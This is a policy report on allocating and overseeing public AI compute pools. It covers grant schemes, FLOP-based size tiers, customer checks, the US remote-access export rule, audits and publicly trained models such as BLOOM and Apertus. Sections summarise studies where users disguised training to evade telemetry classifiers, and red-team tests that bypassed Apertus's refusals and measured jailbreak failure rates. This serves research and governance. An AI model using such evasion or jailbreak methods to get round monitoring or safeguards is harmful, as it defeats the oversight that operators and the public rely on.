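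The British call reduces the funder's work by making applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant receives up to five, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to review them on time. Applicants never score proposals that compete directly with their own, so marking a rival down gains them nothing. But five reviews are harder for a three-person start-up to complete than for a large laboratory, and applicants may not be experts in the subjects of the proposals they review.

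A queue is quicker and cheaper than a competition for small grants. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises a decision within two working days, with no competition between applicants. This works while there is enough capacity for everyone who qualifies. In a shortage, a queue favours applicants who heard about the call first and had their paperwork ready, usually organisations that already deal with the operator.

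Vouchers let users buy commercial cloud services instead of waiting for a government machine. In July 2026, the UK's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small firms up to £400,000 of credit each. Davies and Vipra, in *Computing Commons* (2025), warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the dominant cloud companies and can't by themselves make a country less dependent on them. The government also has to rely on those companies to notice misuse.

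A percentage discount also excludes users who can't afford the remaining price. At India's average price, 100,000 GPU-hours would cost a start-up about ₹6.9 million after the 40% subsidy, more than the ₹5 million in annual revenue that qualifies a start-up to apply.

Lotteries are useful when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. UKRI sorts Gateway applications into three tiers. It serves the top tier first, draws lots if there isn't enough compute for everyone, and gives priority to people who have never used the pool. Applications in the middle tier may then get what remains, also partly at random. This gives newcomers a fairer chance and makes lobbying less useful.

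A lottery that lets one person enter many times gives better odds to those who can submit more applications. UKRI lets a researcher submit any number of Gateway applications and use generative AI to prepare them. Each application still has to pass a review, but a well-staffed group can produce more good ones than a lone researcher. A limit on live applications per person would be a simple remedy.

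Lotteries also let evaluators test whether the compute made a difference, by comparing the later results of people who won and lost the same draw and so differ only by chance. The UK's cloud pilot provides for a ballot if demand is too high, and the ministry in charge expects both successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in its evaluation. If enough of the ballot's losers respond, the results would be much better evidence than success stories from grant holders.

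Governments also reserve capacity for work they consider strategic. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* includes among its criteria for grants of up to 1 million GPU-hours relevance to UK capability and a path to growth. Adra reports that EuroHPC gives priority to winners of a European start-up prize without evaluating them again. The UK can also pause ordinary users' access for urgent national needs, which seems sensible for a pandemic or a major cyberattack.

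Reservation is riskier when officials routinely use it to pick companies, because they may back the firms that lobby best. Davies and Vipra recommend insulating decisions about public compute from industry lobbying. The grants can also be large. Eight start-ups with the maximum Sovereign AI grant would use as much compute as the whole AI open access call, which had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours to cover all the universities, firms and public bodies that applied.

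### The case against judging merit

Some advocates of shared compute would allocate it without judging merit. They argue that review favours ideas reviewers already like and misses people who would never apply for a grant. A pool could instead give everyone the same modest amount, as a universal basic income does with money. Safety research might gain from this if its best new ideas come from outsiders.

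Funders worry that some users of such a scheme would do harm, and that most of the compute might go to work the funder never meant to support. Small equal shares limit harm only if causing it takes a lot of compute, and they do nothing to keep compute for the intended work. Advocates therefore accept restricting access to projects in eligible fields, without judging how good each project is. NAIRR's first call, for example, emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Checking eligibility takes less work than ranking projects, though applicants will stretch their descriptions to fit and someone still has to judge the borderline cases.

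For the UK's Rapid Access route, UKRI asks whether the project is in scope, whether the compute would add value and whether anyone has raised concerns about compliance. This brief review seems right for grants of 5,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, where a disappointing project wastes little compute and a detailed review could use more resources than it saves. It would be hard to defend for the largest British grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, because one project would take up all of Isambard-AI for nearly 11 days and hundreds of smaller users would have to wait or go without.

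### What a size tier catches

All the pools except NAIRR divide grants by GPU-hours, and larger requests generally get more scrutiny. How much protection this gives depends on what a GPU-hour can do. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. One hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

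A grant of 5,000 GPU-hours gives about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in EU law, needs about 7 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,400 such grants or all of Isambard-AI for about 53 days. Nobody could do a run that size unnoticed in a public pool, and the largest grant on EuroHPC's industrial AI route provides only about a third of the computation. EuroHPC's biggest scientific grants may provide more, since they go up to 3 million node-hours and a node can hold several chips, but experts review those proposals first.

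Three of the largest industrial grants together, however, would be just enough for a very large training run. UKRI sets no limit on the number of applications from one organisation. An operator that wants to know about such runs has to add up the grants held by the same people, even when they apply through different organisations.

Fine-tuning a large model can take only a few GPU-hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a short piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, with five passes through the examples, means processing 25 million tokens. That takes about 10^19 FLOP, or seven GPU-hours. Small jobs often use chips inefficiently, but even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency, this one would take only about 70 GPU-hours.

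A project that runs a model can also stay below the limits. The IndiaAI guide suggests a server with eight A100 chips for running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B for a few users at a time. A grant of 5,000 GPU-hours would run that server continuously for 26 days.

| Job | GPU-hours | Would a tier that starts at 50,000 GPU-hours catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | Yes |
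| Training run of 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | Yes |
| Training run of 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | No |
| Running a 70-billion-weight model on eight chips for a month | 5,800 | No |
| Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples | 7 to 70 | No |

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A tier that started at seven GPU-hours would cover the fine-tuning run, but it would also cover practically every other user, so it would no longer distinguish between them. Some harmful uses are also very cheap, such as the $42 network attacks in AISI's tests.

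Size tiers help prevent one danger, that someone trains a powerful new model from scratch on public machines. Open weights make such training less necessary.

### Size, purpose or applicant

Size is still the easiest of the three to enforce, because the operator already meters GPU-hours and users can't exceed their grants by lying about how much they use. It is also a fair guide to how much compute other users give up, so it is a good basis for rationing. It is a poor basis for deciding which projects could be dangerous.

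A project's purpose is a better guide to its danger than its size. A small project on viruses may deserve more questions than a very large one on battery materials, and engineering biology is one of the priority fields in the British open access call. But the operator has to rely on what applicants write about their purpose, because it can see the rough type of job but not the content.

Asking applicants to state their purpose is still worthwhile. Isambard-AI's users may not work outside the scope of their award, so the operator can close an account for a false description without proving that anyone meant harm. Stated purposes are less reliable when they affect the price. An Indian company pays nothing for compute to train a foundation model but at least 60% of the cost for other uses, so it has a strong reason to describe ordinary fine-tuning as foundation-model work.

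Eligibility rules give the operator someone to hold responsible. NAIRR and UKRI both refuse Gmail addresses and expect people to apply through an organisation, which can investigate a complaint or discipline an employee. But an affiliation doesn't show what a person will do. A university student can misuse a model, and a thief can use a professor's account.

The size of a compute request should probably determine how hard applicants must compete, and its purpose whether a specialist reviews the project before it starts. Even in the smallest tier, a short question about work with pathogens or offensive hacking would take most applicants a minute. It would not stop a determined liar, but it would identify honest researchers who had not thought about the risk and make it easier to act against dishonest ones later.

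### Small and foreign institutions

Rules that look neutral can favour large institutions. The British open access call requires academic projects to have a leader at lecturer level or above, which rules out many junior researchers. India's revenue and funding floor excludes the youngest start-ups. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that subsidised compute replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, since a pool that sells below the market price has to vet applicants to avoid waste. A large university can give that paperwork to a research office, but a small college may have nobody to do it.

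Practical help can offset some of this. EuroHPC's Playground includes guidance for beginners, and the British cloud pilot offers software engineers to projects that need them. Short application forms also help, but the operator then knows less about each user. That is reasonable for a small grant if the operator can stop a job later.

Foreign institutions face a firmer barrier. A university in Kenya could not apply on its own to the American, European or British pool. EuroHPC is the most open of the three. The countries eligible for time on its older machines include Armenia, Tunisia, Ukraine and the UK. Governments have good reasons to put their own taxpayers first, and can investigate domestic institutions more easily than foreign ones. Export controls also restrict who may use advanced chips.

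However, an applicant's location is a weak predictor of whether they are dangerous, and exclusion also harms safety because excluded researchers can't use public compute to test models or find flaws. People who intend harm can still download open weights and rent chips from a commercial provider, perhaps one with looser screening.

A possible middle way is to admit foreign researchers as partners on domestic projects. Isambard-AI's terms allow accounts for employees of any institution named on the award, subject to sanctions and export rules, so a foreign scientist may be able to join a project that a British institution is responsible for. NAIRR leaves less room for this because it requires every user to work through a US-based organisation.

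## Checking users and workloads on shared compute

Public compute pools admit people largely based on what they write about themselves. Later checks can confirm some of it, such as who owns a company, but are much weaker at establishing what a user does with the chips. For example, if a five-person British firm wins 10,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune an open-weight model on medical notes, it is easier to confirm who owns the firm than whether it used the hours for that work.

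### One project from sign-up to closing report

The operator starts with a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and who owns and runs it. For this firm, that means checking its registration, directors and owners, and verifying an account for each person who will log in. Heim and colleagues point out that such records help investigators trace an incident. The operator still can't tell whether a director is acting for someone else or who is using a shared login.

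The next step is to screen users against sanctions lists and ask about foreign ownership, since export law can depend on where a parent company is based. Common names produce false matches, so a match should only prompt a closer look. A clean result is also limited evidence, because screening will miss an owner who is not listed in any register.

The firm then signs the acceptable-use terms. The signed terms establish what the operator may do, though the operator can't use them to predict the firm's conduct. They should state which records the operator keeps and when its staff may open a user's files. Otherwise, any later inspection will start with a dispute over whether the operator is allowed to carry it out.

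Once jobs start, the system counts chips and hours. The grant would run eight chips continuously for 52 days. A harmful fine-tuning run of 70 GPU-hours would use less than 1% of it and could easily pass as part of the approved project.

Alerts flag departures from the plan, such as a login from an unexpected country, a sudden jump in use or a very large transfer out of the pool. A full copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so transferring it would be noticeable, but so would transferring an ordinary set of medical scans. Most alerts will have innocent explanations. The reviewer should ask for evidence that can be checked, such as the log of a training run, because a dishonest user can make up a plausible story.

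If the answer isn't convincing, the operator can pause the job, keep the records and suspend the account, but it can't recover files the user has already taken. Someone who had no part in the first decision should decide whether to end the grant.

At the end of the project, the firm submits a report on its results. The operator can compare the report with the metered hours, but the firm chooses what to include and can leave out a second model. Pool operators should ask directly which models the project produced, where the weights are now and who holds them.

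### What needs inspection

| Question | Usage records | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, for how long? | Yes | Not needed |
| Did data leave the pool? | Amount and destination | What the files contained |
| Was the job training a model? | Usually | Yes |
| What data went into the model? | No | Yes, if the user hands over the real data |
| Did the user remove safeguards? | No | Yes, by testing the finished model |
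| Did the user run a safety test? | No | Yes, from code and results |

Usage records are worst where several users share one chip. Operators divide chips through virtualisation, software that makes one machine look like several. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this hides low-level readings and makes it hard to tell which user did what. Small projects are the most likely to share chips, and they also get the least scrutiny when they are admitted.

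Inspection can also fail if the user later supplies different code from what ran. An operator can detect this by saving a digital fingerprint of each program when the job starts. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but it will not match if the user later produces a different version.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove a particular fact, such as which safety test they had run, without showing the operator anything else. They thought this still needed research and development.

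### How accurately usage records identify training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce are enough to identify training. The readings, taken once a second, include power, temperature and memory use, but no code or data. The researchers did 1,404 runs of about 160 different workloads on nine types of chip and gave the results to a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups.

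This works because training a model on a piece of text takes more energy than running the model on it. A model in use makes one forward pass through its weights for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the same text needs roughly three times the energy. A user can spread that energy over a longer period or train less, but can't avoid it altogether.

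In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead used a probe around a chip's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training.

| Test | Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Power probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, running a model, or non-AI work) |
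| Other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% | Not given as a single rate |
| Detection of the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier | 43 to 87% | 48 to 88%; at least 98% with an added rule |

Rahman and Tajdari's system averaged 95.2% against new disguises by people who couldn't study the classifier. The 43 to 87% range comes from evaders who knew how an earlier version worked. Training across several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected, so large runs are easier to catch than small ones. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

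A 3% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong when hidden training is rare. Suppose users submit 10,000 jobs that they say do not involve training, but 100 of them do. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training, so it would flag about 99 of those 100 jobs. It would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so three out of four flags would be wrong. In the study, 97% of flags were right, but most of the runs there were training. The rates come from 30-second stretches of activity, so an operator could wait for repeated flags before contacting anyone. Raising the threshold for a flag would spare more honest users but miss more hidden training.

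For most public pools, the bigger problem is that training is allowed. The medical firm has permission to fine-tune, so correctly flagging that it is training a model would not help the operator. Neither study tried to distinguish harmful from harmless training. Classification helps when the work contradicts the award, for example if a climate simulation project starts training a language model, or when an operator wants to find large runs split between accounts. Operators should respond to a flag by asking the user about the work, and given these error rates, they should never suspend an account automatically.

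### The US rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now requires some data centres abroad to check who is behind their customers. BIS, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, said in its announcement that the rule aimed to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

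The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Under the rule's text, the restrictions depend on who uses a data centre, wherever it is located. This is broader than Johnson's description, which applies them to data centres in those countries.

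A licence is needed only when the data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, that many chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in roughly a year. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together, so splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings does not reduce the total.

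| Situation | Licence |
|---|---|
| Someone ships chips, knowing that they will serve covered companies above the threshold | The shipper needs one first |
| A data centre starts such a service after it has the chips | The owner, operator or other party making the change needs one |
| A data centre already provided the service before publication | It needs one within 90 days to continue, or risks future export restrictions |
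| Someone ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The shipper needs one, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the shipper meets reporting terms |

BIS decides applications involving remote access case by case. It expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Because the rules also cover indirect access, a data centre that sells to a reseller should find out who the reseller's customers are.

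The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer is running as well as who owns it. Usage records are weak evidence of what a customer is running, so operators will probably depend on contracts and customers' own descriptions.

The rule took effect on publication, as its text specifies, and Morrison Foerster confirms the date as 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Earlier reports described the 90 days differently. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. BIS is taking comments until 19 January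 2027 and could still revise the rule.

Ordinary public grants fall far below the threshold. Even the largest British one, 1.4 million GPU-hours, averages only 160 chips if the user spreads it over a year. A European pool would have to give several grants of that size to Chinese-owned firms before the rule affected it. India's pool may be more exposed because its chips come from private cloud companies, whose data centres may also serve other customers who count towards the threshold.

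### Earlier American checks on cloud customers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that a supplier would have needed a licence to ship to it. The new rule narrows that position by applying the licence requirement to the chips and their use.

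The 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to also cover domestic customers who used compute on the scale of the most advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers were in some cases supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export a trained model and apply for a licence if necessary. BIS never enforced the system. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed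 it.

Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes warning signs that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published for chip sellers, such as a buyer who gives no final installation address or a data centre that can't confirm it has the necessary infrastructure. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. In May, BIS confirmed that an existing licence requirement for chip exports depends on where a company is headquartered, even when its subsidiary is elsewhere, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

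The remaining requirement is mainly an ownership check. The November rule does not require data centres to look for dangerous work by American, British or Indian customers, so a public compute pool that wants to prevent such work must address it in its own terms.

### Auditing the operator and its users

Operators need checking too. They may be lenient with a prestigious laboratory, or ignore alerts because they are short of staff. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with banks and airlines, which already have to verify identities and keep records for governments. A similar duty for public compute pools could be fairly simple.

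The funder wants the programme to look successful, which makes it a poor auditor. It should appoint an outside auditor that has no grant from the pool, and should publish the findings even if they are unflattering. An annual audit seems right for any pool that could support a training run of 10^24 FLOP, or about 690,000 GPU-hours. Smaller centres could have one every three years, with an extra audit after a serious incident.

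An auditor could reasonably start with a random sample of 60 project files. If the operator had skipped a required check in 5% of projects, the chance of finding at least one case would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For a failure that affects only 1% of projects, the chance falls to 45%. The auditor should therefore also read every file on the largest grants, on work with pathogens or offensive hacking, and on suspended accounts. With the funder's permission, the auditor could also send a few invented applications to test whether staff do the checks that the files record.

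Checks on users should be lighter. The operator could randomly pick one in 50 finished projects and ask for the code, a description of the data and, where relevant, the final model. Because selection is random, being picked doesn't imply suspicion. These checks would probably miss a single bad project, but they would give every user some reason to keep honest records.

An operator's own logs are weaker evidence against the operator than against its users. Ordinary users can't alter readings that the operator collects, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that whoever controls the machines could forge or replay them. Readings from a probe on the power cable would be harder to fake, but the probe needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on only one chip. The probe may be worthwhile for checking an international agreement, but it seems excessive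 for a university computing centre. An auditor could compare total metered hours with the building's electricity use, which would expose only large omissions.

Each year the pool should publish the number of refused applicants, reviewed alerts, false alerts, suspensions and successful appeals. It should withhold the exact settings that trigger an alert and the names of people under suspicion.

### Confidentiality, cost and academic freedom

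Companies and researchers may worry that monitoring will expose unpublished work. Readings taken once a second contain no code or data, which addresses much of this concern. Finer physical measurements reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure of AI models, and even their weights. An operator should therefore collect only the once-a-second readings and delete them after a fixed period.

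Identity checks create a privacy risk, because a compute pool that stores copies of thousands of passports becomes a target for thieves. The pool can reduce this risk by relying on university login systems for most users and keeping identity files separate from records of their work. If an inspection involves patient data, the inspector should examine the data where it is held, in the kind of secure environment that hospitals already use for research.

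Rahman and Tajdari measured no slowdown from collecting the readings, whereas a more detailed profiling tool can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long. Staff time is the larger burden. A centre that checks 1,000 honest non-training jobs a month would get about 31 false alarms, which would take more than 15 hours to handle at half an hour each. That is manageable for a national facility but a lot for a centre with two technicians. Funders could run identity checks and screening centrally and leave small centres with metering and a short list of serious alerts.

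The academic freedom objection is harder to answer. Someone studying how a model's safeguards fail may do exactly what an attacker does, and will set off the same alerts. If the usual response is suspension, researchers will avoid the subject or move to a commercial cloud. Pools can reduce this risk by approving sensitive work in advance and noting the approval on the account. Reviewers should check only whether the work matches the award, and a suspended user should get written reasons and a decision on any appeal within days. Some researchers will still avoid work that might be questioned, which is a good reason to open files only after a specific alert or a random draw.

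Operators should also avoid turning ownership checks into nationality checks. The November rule depends on who owns or controls a customer, unlike the June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos. Having a Chinese doctoral student does not make a British university a Chinese company, though other export rules may apply to individuals.

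## Proposals for public infrastructure that supplies both compute and models

Some projects on public machines plan from the start to publish the models they train. France's Jean Zay supercomputer trained BLOOM, released in 2022, and Switzerland's Alps trained Apertus, released in 2025. In both cases, public money supplied a finished model to people who had never been given access to shared compute. A public machine can also host models for study without releasing their weights, which leaves the operator in control of them.

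### A national pool with models on it

While the United States was still designing NAIRR, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group in Oxford, argued for giving researchers access to hosted models. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed that NAIRR offer a programming interface to large trained models as well as chips and data. Researchers could spend their compute grants on querying these models, including those that companies hosted on their own machines. They could also fine-tune models, compare them and study their inner workings, all without receiving the weights.

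Querying an existing model for research would be cheap compared with training one. A published study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably used 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received 10,000 answers of the same length. Those 400,000 tokens would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. Training Google's PaLM model cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million.

Anderljung and colleagues expected obtaining models to be the hardest part of providing them through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR could expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to offer it through the platform, and the government could require access to its own high-stakes models. Companies might want payment for their models and good security for their trade secrets. To limit misuse, the operator would give researchers easy access to most models but require them to apply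 for the riskier ones. It could also restrict how researchers queried or modified the models, and would watch for suspicious use, such as generating political content in bulk.

The proposal rested on a prediction that companies would become more reluctant to let others download their models. The prediction was half right, since the strongest models are still closed, but open-weight models now follow within months, and researchers can do much of the work on a downloaded copy. An interface is now most useful for closed frontier models and for any model that a public body has decided not to publish.

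GovAI also wanted NAIRR to review the risks of models built on its machines. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) suggested requirements that rise with the compute a project uses. A small project would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A very large one would follow the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and go through a longer review that covered publication. NAIRR could also require an outside audit or a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Or it could let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they found.

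The proposal bases its thresholds on compute because models generally become more capable with more of it, and because nobody can reliably predict what a general model will be used for. It would set the thresholds at a fraction of the compute used for leading models, with lower thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where the best models need much less.

These size tiers miss harmful fine-tuning but catch large models trained from scratch. The operator could also review such a model before its weights leave the pool.

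### What has been adopted

The United States has adopted some of the access proposal but little of the review proposal. When the NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024, OpenAI donated credits for its models, and Anthropic offered a few researchers interface access to Claude. These offers fall short of a common platform where researchers could compare many models under one set of safeguards. The pilot still has no size tiers that could trigger a risk review, and the tiers in Europe and Britain serve mainly to ration chips.

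Switzerland has built something closer to GovAI's platform. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, launched an interface to Apertus and other language models in July 2026 for all its users, and through them for Swiss academics generally. A research group can now use these models without its own chips. The service does little to prevent misuse of Apertus, though, because anyone CSCS turned away could download the weights.

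### BLOOM on Jean Zay

BLOOM was developed by BigScience, a research collaboration whose members were volunteers or had an agreement with their employer, according to the model card in *Stronger Together* (2023). The French government paid for the computer used to train it, which was housed at a centre of the state research organisation CNRS. GENCI, the national agency for high-performance computing, granted the computing time, according to *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024). *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper, credits the centre's staff with support throughout. GENCI therefore decided who could use the computer, while BigScience decided what to train and how to release it.

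BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated at six operations per weight per token. BigScience published the weights in July 2022, along with accounts of the training data, the difficulties it met and its evaluation methods.

BLOOM's licence was one of the first Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let anyone use a model except for listed purposes. It bars use for harm, deception, exploitation and impersonation, and is meant to keep the model out of high-risk areas such as law enforcement and healthcare.

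Its preparations for release were mostly documents, including an ethical charter, the licence and the model card. These help a conscientious user avoid mistakes but reveal little about what a hostile user could do. In 2022, few developers tested whether their models could help with weapons or hacking.

### Apertus on Alps

The launch of Alps, a public machine with about 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, triggered the Swiss project's decision to build a model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include one of the project's leaders. The team wanted to know whether a public machine could handle training near the frontier. They also wanted Switzerland to control AI systems of its own, and to show that developers could respect the rights of people whose data they used.

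EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with CSCS. According to EPFL's release statement, *Apertus*, the public contribution was more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps, plus money from the board that oversees the institutes. The telecoms company Swisscom also contributed. The GPU-hours were about seven times the largest British grant, though they also covered some specialised models.

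The institutions published Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also released the training code, the tests, copies of the model from different points in training, and scripts for rebuilding the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) state in the technical report *Apertus* that the training data contained 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. Training the larger model therefore took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 16 times as much as BLOOM.

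The model is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. The Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership of ETH Zurich and EPFL, adds an acceptable use policy. Under it, users agree to cover any claims that third parties bring against the two universities over their use of the model. Someone who gets a copy from another site may never have seen or accepted this policy, so the universities probably can't rely on it against the people most likely to cause trouble.

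Before training, the team removed personal data and toxic text, and left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even where the pages had been collected years earlier. Respecting opt-outs cut the main English dataset from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues hoped to limit what the model knew rather than rely on refusals, which users of an open-weight model can remove. However, the filters they describe target copyright, privacy and toxicity, and wouldn't remove an ordinary textbook on chemistry or virology.

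After training, the team ran standard safety tests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes attempts to trick the model, the 70-billion-weight Apertus failed 31.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 10.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

The manual tests give more information about the danger of releasing weights. Testers first bypassed the model's refusals and then asked about weapons. Apertus produced fragments of instructions that might alarm a layperson, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than other easily available sources. When testers described procedures that experts know to be dangerous, the model did not identify any of them as a way to make a weapon. The tests for military tactics had a similar result.

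This was a sensible test of marginal risk, and better than measuring refusals alone. It doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model on specialist material.

Less common languages were a particular concern because Apertus writes some of them better than earlier open models could, and so might help people spread disinformation in them. Detection software still caught the model's text in the languages the team tested, and human readers could also spot it in the least common ones. However, the model was less resistant to false medical claims in these languages. The team judged this acceptable for release because other open-weight models did much worse, but that may not reassure speakers of a language in which Apertus is the first usable model.

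| | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the compute | GENCI | CSCS |
| Who developed and released the model | BigScience | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS |
| Training compute of the largest model | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Licence | RAIL, with barred uses | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy |
| Main checks before release | Charter, licence and model card | Data filters, safety benchmarks, manual misuse tests |

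The institutions that ran the supercomputer used for Apertus also trained, tested and released the model. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* had announced in July 2025 that the model would come out in late summer. The team reported finding nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". That may well be right for a model of this strength, but a team that has already promised a release date is badly placed to decide against publishing.

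By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the*). The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Version 1.5 can also process images and audio and is better at using software tools (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*, 29 July 2026). The 2025 misuse tests covered a text-only model, so they are not good evidence about version 1.5.

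### Larger shared projects

Many proposals for an international AI laboratory are based on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory funded this way could afford training runs that few governments would pay for alone.

CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The publication rule would be risky for an AI laboratory if "results" included weights, because a laboratory strong enough to justify its cost could produce models too dangerous to publish. CERN's accelerator is a better precedent for the models. Scientists apply for time on it and take home their data, but the machine stays at CERN. An AI laboratory could publish its research and give visiting scientists access to its models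 only through an interface.

In February 2025, the European Commission described its planned AI gigafactories as akin to a "CERN for AI" and announced a €20 billion fund for them. The gigafactories would be public-private partnerships where scientists and companies of all sizes could train very large models. This makes them larger compute pools rather than a joint laboratory, and each user could have to decide separately whether to publish its model weights.

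"Public AI" is a looser label for efforts to build an alternative to corporate AI. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) lists the Mozilla Foundation, Open Future and Brookings among the institutions that have called for it, and treats Apertus as a big step in that direction. Davies and Vipra compare two definitions. Mozilla's criteria are public goods, a focus on people the market serves badly, and uses in the public interest. The Public AI network asks for affordable access, public control and permanent funding. Both definitions are mostly about who benefits. Mozilla's mentions applications whose security risks make them unsuitable for private development, but neither includes a rule for when to withhold a model.

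Two public AI programmes already use Apertus. The Public AI Inference Utility offers it to people outside Switzerland on computing power donated by companies and public bodies, including Amazon Web Services and CSCS. Donors can stop giving, so the service is risky to depend on. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started in February 2025 with about $400 million. It chose Apertus for its chatbot after an independent evaluation of open models' origins, openness, governance and language ability, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Both programmes can block abuse of their own services but not of downloaded copies of the model.

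Governments made weaker commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They backed a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which aims to widen affordable access to basic AI resources, and supported open-source AI in general terms. The charter does not require any compute pool to admit foreign researchers.

| Proposal | Funding | Governing body | Access | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
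| GovAI's version of NAIRR | US research budget | The pool's operator | Researchers, with an extra application for risky models | Monitoring, limits on use, stricter review of large projects |
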